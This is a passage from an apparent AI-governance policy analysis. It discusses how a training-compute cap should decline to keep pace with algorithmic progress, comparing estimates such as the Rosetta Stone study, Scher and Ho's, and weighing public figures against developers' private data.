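A threshold used as a cap should fall at the rate of frontier progress, not catch-up progress, because catch-up progress includes gains from distilling stronger models. Nobody would be training such models under a working cap, although developers could still distill those trained before it. The rate also has to reflect the best methods in use anywhere, since one unusually efficient developer is enough to defeat a cap.

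Of the published estimates, only the Rosetta Stone study gives direct figures for frontier progress. Its median gain is 0.4 units a year, and its figure for how much capability rises with compute is 0.168. To cancel that gain, a cap would have to fall by a factor of e^(0.4/0.168), or about 11, each year. But across the study's full range of yearly gains, that factor runs from 1.8 to about 14,000, which is too wide to support a schedule.

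Barnett instead cites catch-up estimates of 3 to 60 times a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the lowest of the four caps, 10^24 FLOP. It sets the cap slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. At the rates Barnett cites, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 under that cap after only one year at the lowest rate, or about three months at the highest.

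The draft agreement also partly addresses the lack of a reliable rate. It would require monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and evaluating the resulting models, so the agency in charge could see how much capability developers were getting from a given amount of compute. This would measure progress at the scale where the cap applies, which existing estimates don't do. Even so, the drafters say they would prefer to limit capability itself.

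The cap would also change the rate of algorithmic progress, though probably not by much on its own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates what share of known innovations researchers could still have developed under caps of different sizes, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Restrictions on research should slow progress, so a rate estimated from earlier years would be too high if they were in place. Larsen and colleagues, discussing limits on pretraining loss, add that better methods developers find but don't use could leak or be stolen.

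Any declining cap eventually reaches training runs too small to monitor. A cap would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about four years if it shrank by a factor of 3 each year, and in just over one year if it shrank by a factor of 60. According to the draft agreement, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because dangerous training runs may already be smaller than the agreements' designers assumed.

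### The estimates side by side

No estimate in the table serves the purpose of picking out the leading models, because that requires current compute figures instead of a rate.

| Estimate | Purpose it could serve | Domain | Scale of the models | Last year of data | Can outsiders recompute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | Fixed capability, without post-training | Text prediction | Mostly 4 × 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP | 2023 | Yes |
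| Hernandez and Brown | Fixed capability | Image classification | About 10^16 to 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 2019 | Yes, by retraining the models |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Fixed capability | Image classification | AlexNet (5 × 10^17 FLOP) and later models | 2022 | Mostly, from published papers |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Correcting other rates for scale | Text prediction | Up to 10^18 FLOP, extrapolated to 10^23 and beyond | 2023 | The experiments, but not the extrapolation |
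| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone | Fixed capability or cap | 38 benchmarks | Leading models, plus 12 Llama models | 2025 | Partly; many compute figures are guesses |
| Scher | Fixed capability, with post-training and distillation | Ten benchmarks | Recent models | 2025 | Partly, for the same reason |
| Whitfill and colleagues, task length | Fixed capability | Software tasks | Recent models | 2025 | Partly, for the same reason |
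| Ho's best guess | Fixed capability, with post-training | General | All | Early 2026 | No; it is a judgment |
| Loss curves from Pachocki and Kaplan | Cap, if the companies add compute figures | Each company's own code | Leading models | 2026 | No |

The estimates that outsiders can recompute fully are the oldest and cover the smallest models. Benchmark-based estimates run to 2025 but depend on guesses about training compute, and the 2026 loss data belong to the companies. A legislature can't currently base its threshold on an estimate that is recent, relevant to large models and possible for outsiders to check.

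Four of the central rates fall between 2 and 4 times a year: 2.8 for pretraining, 2.5 in Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers, 3.5 for task length and 2.1 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Their closeness doesn't establish a rate in that range, because they measure different things. For example, Gundlach and colleagues held the training data fixed, while the pretraining estimate includes better data, so those two rates should differ if both are accurate.

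The higher rates, a factor of 6 a year in the Rosetta Stone study and 16 in Scher's median, come from recent models and benchmark scores. Some of the gap between these and the lower estimates is probably real, because the higher ones include at least part of the gains from post-training and cover years when capabilities improved faster. Some of it probably comes from small samples and training aimed at benchmarks. The method matters too, since Hernandez and Brown also tracked the least compute needed for a fixed score and found a factor of only 1.7 a year, for much older models.

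### One anchor or several

A single anchor estimate is easier to defend in court and for developers to plan around. Everyone can look up the same study, and if an error in it is corrected, it is clear what has to change. But the threshold inherits every flaw in that study, including any bias that its interval does not account for.

Combining estimates spreads that risk, but only if they all measure what the law needs. Averaged in halvings per year, the Rosetta Stone study's estimate of 6 times a year and Scher's of 16 give about 9.8 times a year. Adding the pretraining estimate of 2.8 lowers the average to about 6.5, which would make the threshold 3.5 times as high after three years. The pretraining estimate leaves out post-training, so in a law meant to catch a dangerous capability, including it would change what the law tracks, even if it were done out of caution about the evidence.

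A single estimate that matches the law's purpose is a better basis for the schedule than an average of all the available estimates. The others are more useful as a check. If a second estimate implied a rate more than twice or less than half the schedule's rate for two reviews in a row, the regulator would have to investigate and remeasure how much compute the capability takes. The schedule would stay predictable in the meantime, which answers one of the main worries Arnold and Bernardo describe about updating the threshold.

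A regulator could also set the threshold without an anchor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold, using capability evaluations to calibrate it and leaving a substantial safety margin because evaluations are imprecise. This approach relies on recent measurements instead of an old trend, but the paper doesn't specify which evaluations to use. If the panel meets late or can't agree, the threshold stays where it is. A declining schedule that applies unless the panel replaces it would keep lowering the threshold in those cases.

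### A dated public figure or a current private one

Developers could calculate a much more current rate than outsiders could, because they know how much compute their models used and can rerun old methods. For this reason, Heim and Koessler consider effective compute most suitable for use inside companies. But the companies have a stake in the result and commercial reasons to keep the data private. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors where the company stands. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment reflect the same concern.

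Independent evaluators inside the companies may offer a way around this. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams and let them monitor key metrics. If evaluators at several developers each calculated a rate of algorithmic progress in the same way, a regulator could publish only the average, which would reveal less about any one company. Statistical agencies similarly publish industry totals without releasing each firm's figures. But with only a few leading developers, a company could remove its own figure from the average and learn a good deal about the others.

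Developers gain by staying silent if the default rate comes from an old public study and is probably too slow. The law could also give them a reason to disclose by deliberately setting the default somewhat fast, so that a developer who thinks it is wrong has to produce evidence to slow it down. The regulator should then require complete records for all recent models, checked by an evaluator, because a company could otherwise choose the comparisons that showed the least progress.

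The age of the estimate matters more for a cap than for a notification duty. An old public estimate is tolerable for a notification duty, because a developer who slips under the threshold for a year or two can still be covered after the next review. With a cap, a year's delay could allow someone to train a model the cap was meant to prevent, and no later correction would undo that. A government would therefore need current data from inside the companies before it could rely on a cap.
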